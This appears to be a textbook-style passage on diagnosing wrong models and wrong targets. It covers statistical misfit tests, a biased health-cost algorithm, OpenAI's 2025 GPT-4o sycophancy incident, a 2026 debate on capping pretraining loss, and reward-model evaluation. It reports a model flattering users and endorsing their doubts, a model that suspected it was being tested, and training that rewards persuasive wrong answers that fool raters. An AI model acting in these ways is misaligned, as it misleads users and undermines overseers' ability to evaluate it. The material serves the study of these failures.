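With the exact box, an engineer who enlarges the family first will then find that changing the loss makes no difference, and may conclude that squared error was fine, while one who changes the loss first will halve the task risk and may blame squared error. With the imprecise box, the two changes lower the task risk by 4.0 and 4.5 separately and by 8.5 together, so each fixes a separate part of the problem. An engineer can distinguish these situations only by testing the changes both separately and together.

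A successful change therefore shows that a remedy works, but not that the part changed was the only cause of the problem, as in the dispute over the four noisy points. Nor does a failed change show that the original part was right. Training on the true costs of errors made the X-ray classifiers worse by their own weighted loss, because the weights also increased the training gap. Someone who ran only that experiment might have concluded that the costs didn't matter.

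### Tests that use only the training variables

Statisticians have developed several tests that can expose a wrong model family without a separate measure of the task.

A residual is an outcome minus its prediction. The residuals of the flat line that least squares fitted to y = x² are negative in the middle and positive at both ends, so a plot of them is U-shaped, and the shape gets clearer with more data. Residual plots can also help find a missing input. If the repair firm plotted its residuals against the exact box, it would see −10 minutes for every unticked repair and +90 for every ticked one.

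Calibration plots similarly check predicted probabilities, by grouping cases by predicted probability and comparing each group's prediction with how often the event happened. The clinic's model of smoking and blood pressure would fail this test, because patients with a predicted risk of 4% and patients with a predicted risk of 16% both fall ill 10% of the time. But good calibration doesn't necessarily make a model useful. A model that predicts the average risk of 20% for every patient is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a doctor decide whom to treat.

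White's information matrix test relies on an identity that holds when the family contains the truth. The average squared slope of the log-likelihood then equals its average curvature with the sign reversed. For the exponential model of repair times, with an average of μ minutes, the slope for a repair of y minutes is μ − y and the curvature is −μ². The test therefore compares

variance of repair times with (average repair time)²

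which should be equal for an exponential distribution. For the firm's repairs they are 900 and 400, a ratio of 2.25. In a sample of 100 repairs from a true exponential distribution, the ratio would usually lie between about 0.6 and 1.4, so the firm would soon learn that its family is wrong.

The test can miss other errors. If repairs took 10 minutes with probability 0.8 and 60 minutes with probability 0.2, the average would be 20 and the variance 400. The ratio would be exactly 1, as it is for an exponential distribution, even though the repair times take only two values.

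A posterior predictive check would catch this. It simulates many data sets from the fitted model, allowing for uncertainty about the parameters, and compares some feature of them with the real data. In almost every simulated set of 100 repairs, the shortest takes under a minute, but no real repair takes less than 10 minutes. The analyst has to choose a revealing feature, however. Comparing average repair times would find nothing wrong, because fitting matches the model's average to that of the data.

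These tools can detect a misfit but don't show whether it matters. The exponential model fails two of them and is still safe for budgeting technicians' hours. Conversely, a firm that knew the exact distribution of repair times would pass every test but still break a tenth of its promises if it quoted the average.

These tests also can't detect that the model predicts the wrong variable. Two hospitals could have identical records of patients' characteristics and costs, even if costs are exactly proportional to medical need at the first, while many of the sickest patients at the second cost little because they can't get care. Any test that uses only the characteristics, the predictions and the recorded costs would give the same result at both hospitals. Yet ranking patients by predicted cost would find the neediest at the first hospital and miss many of them at the second.

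### An accurate forecast of the wrong variable

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) report a real case of this kind. US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. The algorithm in this study predicted each patient's future health-care costs, and hospitals treated the prediction as a score for medical need.

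Outside researchers usually have to guess how such a product works from its behaviour. Obermeyer and colleagues had much better access, including the algorithm's scores and the later costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at an academic hospital. They compared Black and white patients with the same score, first on cost and then on health. They assessed health by the number of chronic conditions and by measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

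The algorithm did well for both groups when judged on cost, but not when judged on health. At the 97th percentile of the score, where the hospital automatically considered patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less, mainly because of unequal access to care. The algorithm correctly learned this difference in spending, so it gave equally sick Black patients lower scores. It already excluded race from its inputs, so removing race could not have fixed the problem.

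The team measured the effect of this gap by simulating a selection without it. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also changed the predicted variable while keeping the patients and inputs the same. When they trained a model to predict total cost, 14.1% of the patients in its top 3% were Black, compared with 26.7% when they trained it to predict the number of chronic conditions. The simulated share of 46.5% therefore measures the disparity rather than what a better target would achieve.

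The team then worked with the algorithm's maker on a national data set. *Race and Algorithms*, in Public Health Post, reports that a new target combining health with cost reduced the bias by 84%. Bias here means the number of extra chronic conditions Black patients had compared with white patients with the same score.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* later built on this case by testing AEquity, a method for finding labels that distort the needs of one group. Using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, AEquity compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as targets and could identify the least biased. The method can screen candidate targets with little data, but it can only choose among recorded outcomes.

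*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows why enlarging the model family with more inputs can make results worse when the target is wrong. Suppose each chronic condition adds $1,000 to a patient's costs and good access to care adds $2,000. A model that uses only the number of conditions ranks a patient with four above a patient with three. A model that also uses access predicts $4,000 for a patient with four conditions and poor access, and $5,000 for one with three and good access. The second model predicts cost better but ranks the healthier patient higher.

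The case also attracted political attention. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* reports that in 2020 Congress asked the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review how health care uses algorithms based on race and ethnicity, and the agency invited evidence from the public. A review limited to algorithms that take race as an input would miss the algorithm in this case, because its bias came from the target.

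### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The hospital audit succeeded because doctors had recorded patients' health separately from their costs. Chatbot developers have no such record of whether an answer was good for the user. In April 2025, OpenAI released a model that did well on nearly all of the company's measures but flattered its users.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail a GPT-4o update that endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data.

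| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought that it felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

OpenAI launched the model because of positive results from users, and later called that decision wrong. It finished the release on 25 April. By 27 April it had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

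The user trial had the same weakness as the new reward signal. Both relied on what users approved of in the moment, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. A model that learned to exploit this preference in training would also do well in the trial, so the trial was not an independent measure of the task. The experts' judgement was vaguer and came without numbers, but it was more independent, so it deserved more weight than it seemed to.

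The incident also shows how changes to a reward can interact. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that a candid answer beats a flattering one by 3 points on the main signal, and that each of two new signals favours the flattering answer by 2 points. The candid answer still leads by 1 point if either new signal is added alone, but trails by 1 if both are added. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights, and it described the cause as probable, not proven.

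Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics are good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and planned an optional early trial for some updates. Its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had promised changes to training and to the model's instructions, and noted that no single default personality could suit 500 million weekly users. The sycophancy tests will catch this fault if it returns, but the other commitments matter more for faults that nobody has thought to test for.

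### What a falling loss says about ability

In November 2026, leading AI developers began to debate whether a model's loss could measure its ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

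Log-perplexity is the average log loss per token, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. GPT-4o's value of 0.904 means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 corresponds to about 47%. OpenAI measured both before reinforcement learning, on its own code that it had kept out of training.

The proposal has a reasonable basis. One number covers many abilities, it doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before the later stages of training. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mostly from better prediction, and expects more of them at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

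Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing Anthropic's losses too. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. The first problem is that loss leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. The table gives figures from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. The ability score is Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks. The two companies' losses are not comparable because they come from different data.

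| Model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Ability score after all training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Models with equal losses can also differ in ability before any reinforcement learning, as Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) note in their work on forecasting how models will do on particular tasks. This can happen because the loss is averaged over all tokens. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, of which ten are hard and decisive. Raising the probability of each hard token from 10% to 90% lowers the average loss by 0.022 and raises the chance of getting all ten right from one in ten billion to 35%. Raising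 the probability of each of the other 990 tokens by about 2% of its value lowers the average loss by the same amount, but the chance of getting all ten hard tokens right stays at one in ten billion.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress is not reflected in the loss. Ivanov used the loss of the base model and the release date to predict the ability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Together, these explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, ability rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models. If the same held for the leading closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

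That estimate is useful but rough. Its 95% interval runs from 35% to 75%, and the release date is a proxy for everything that changed over those 18 months apart from the loss. Developers under a cap would also have more reason to improve the rest of their training, so past rates may understate what they could achieve. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

The relation between loss and ability may not be stable over time either. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR, the evaluation organisation they belong to, found no acceleration of that size in ability scores.

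Comparisons between companies need a further correction. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. If the total log loss on a passage is 120, a model that splits it into 120 tokens averages 1.0 per token and one that splits it into 160 averages 0.75, although both predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters solves this problem. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that differences in training data also affect the scores, and that OpenAI's test set is small.

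Kaplan's second objection is a form of Goodhart's law with the usual direction reversed, because a developer under a cap benefits from a loss that looks worse than it should. The developer could, for example, change how the learning rate decays at the end of a run to raise the measured loss without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

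The third objection is that a cap would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards do the most damage. Kaplan offers some evidence that better base models behave better after later training. Among four Claude models that went through later training at the same time, the misalignment score in automated audits fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better). Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested, which could have improved its score.

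A falling loss is good evidence that a base model is improving, but weaker evidence that the finished system is. The disagreement over policy is smaller than the objections suggest, because Pachocki proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements and Kaplan would keep it as an early warning. Kaplan would add tests of the model's ability after all training is complete, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Comparing GPT-4.5 with o3 is enough to show that these additions are necessary.

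### Checking a reward model

When a language model learns from a reward model, engineers have two training runs to diagnose, and they would like to find faults in the reward model before training the language model. The standard test measures how often the reward model gives the better answer a higher score, using pairs of answers that someone has already judged. RewardBench, a public benchmark from 2024, works this way. In most of its 2025 successor, RewardBench 2, the reward model has to pick one good answer from four.

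The reward's measured accuracy depends heavily on which model generated the answers. In Gans's example of a language model with three possible answers, the reward correctly ranks the first answer above the second but wrongly ranks the rare third answer above both. The table gives the reward's accuracy on pairs of different answers drawn from the starting model and from two policies that training on the reward would produce.

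| Policy that writes the answers | Accuracy of the reward | True acceptability of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 92% | 0.743 |
| Trained with β = 0.04 | 30% | 0.861 |
| Trained with β = 0.01 | Almost 0% | 0.784 |

The reward's accuracy falls from 92% on the starting model's answers to 30% on the later policy's, even though the later policy is better than the starting model. By then the reward has produced most of the improvement it can, and it gets most of the remaining choices wrong. Engineers can't detect this problem from accuracy on the starting model's answers, so they should collect new judgements on the current policy's answers during training instead of relying on a fixed set of pairs.

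Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are, which affects training. With β at 0.1, a difference of 0.01 between two rewards multiplies the odds of the better answer by only 1.1, while a difference of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000. Two reward models that rank every pair correctly can therefore produce very different policies. Razin and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training very slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the policy tends to write.

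How well a benchmark predicts the final result depends on how engineers use the reward model. RewardBench 2 found that its scores closely tracked performance in best-of-n sampling, which makes sense because both tasks consist of picking a good answer from a few candidates. The scores predicted performance in reinforcement learning less reliably, since a high-scoring reward model could still do badly if it came from a different base model than the policy.

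The most direct test is to train a policy on the reward model and have people, or a stronger model, judge its answers at several stages of training. Researchers obtained the over-optimisation curves this way. This test takes far more work than scoring fixed pairs, and its result applies only to that policy and that amount of optimisation.

### When nobody can judge the outcome

Each of these methods eventually compares the model with some judgement of the task. For hard tasks, such as reviewing a long program for hidden flaws, people may not be able to provide a reliable judgement.

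Engineers can sometimes rank models correctly even when raters make many mistakes. Suppose that raters accept 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. A model's expected approval rate is then 0.3 + 0.6 × (its accuracy), so with enough ratings, the more accurate model will rank higher.

The ranking can fail if the raters' error rates depend on the model. Suppose model A is right 70% of the time and raters accept its answers at the rates above, so they approve 72% of them. Model B is right only 60% of the time, but its wrong answers are so persuasive that raters accept 80% of them, which gives it an approval rate of 86%. More raters of the same kind would only make engineers more confident that B is better, and training on these ratings would favour persuasive mistakes.

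Engineers can check for this by slipping in questions whose answers they already know. If raters accept 80% of B's wrong answers on those questions, the fault is visible. In some fields, a program can judge the answers instead, for example by checking each step of a mathematical proof. In others, people can judge an answer later by its outcome, such as whether a patient recovers or a bridge stands.

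None of these methods works for tasks whose answers people can't check, now or later. Raters who do well on questions with known answers may do worse on harder ones, and engineers have no record of correct answers to test them against. The engineers then have only the raters' approval to go on, like a hospital that has records of its patients' costs but not of their health.
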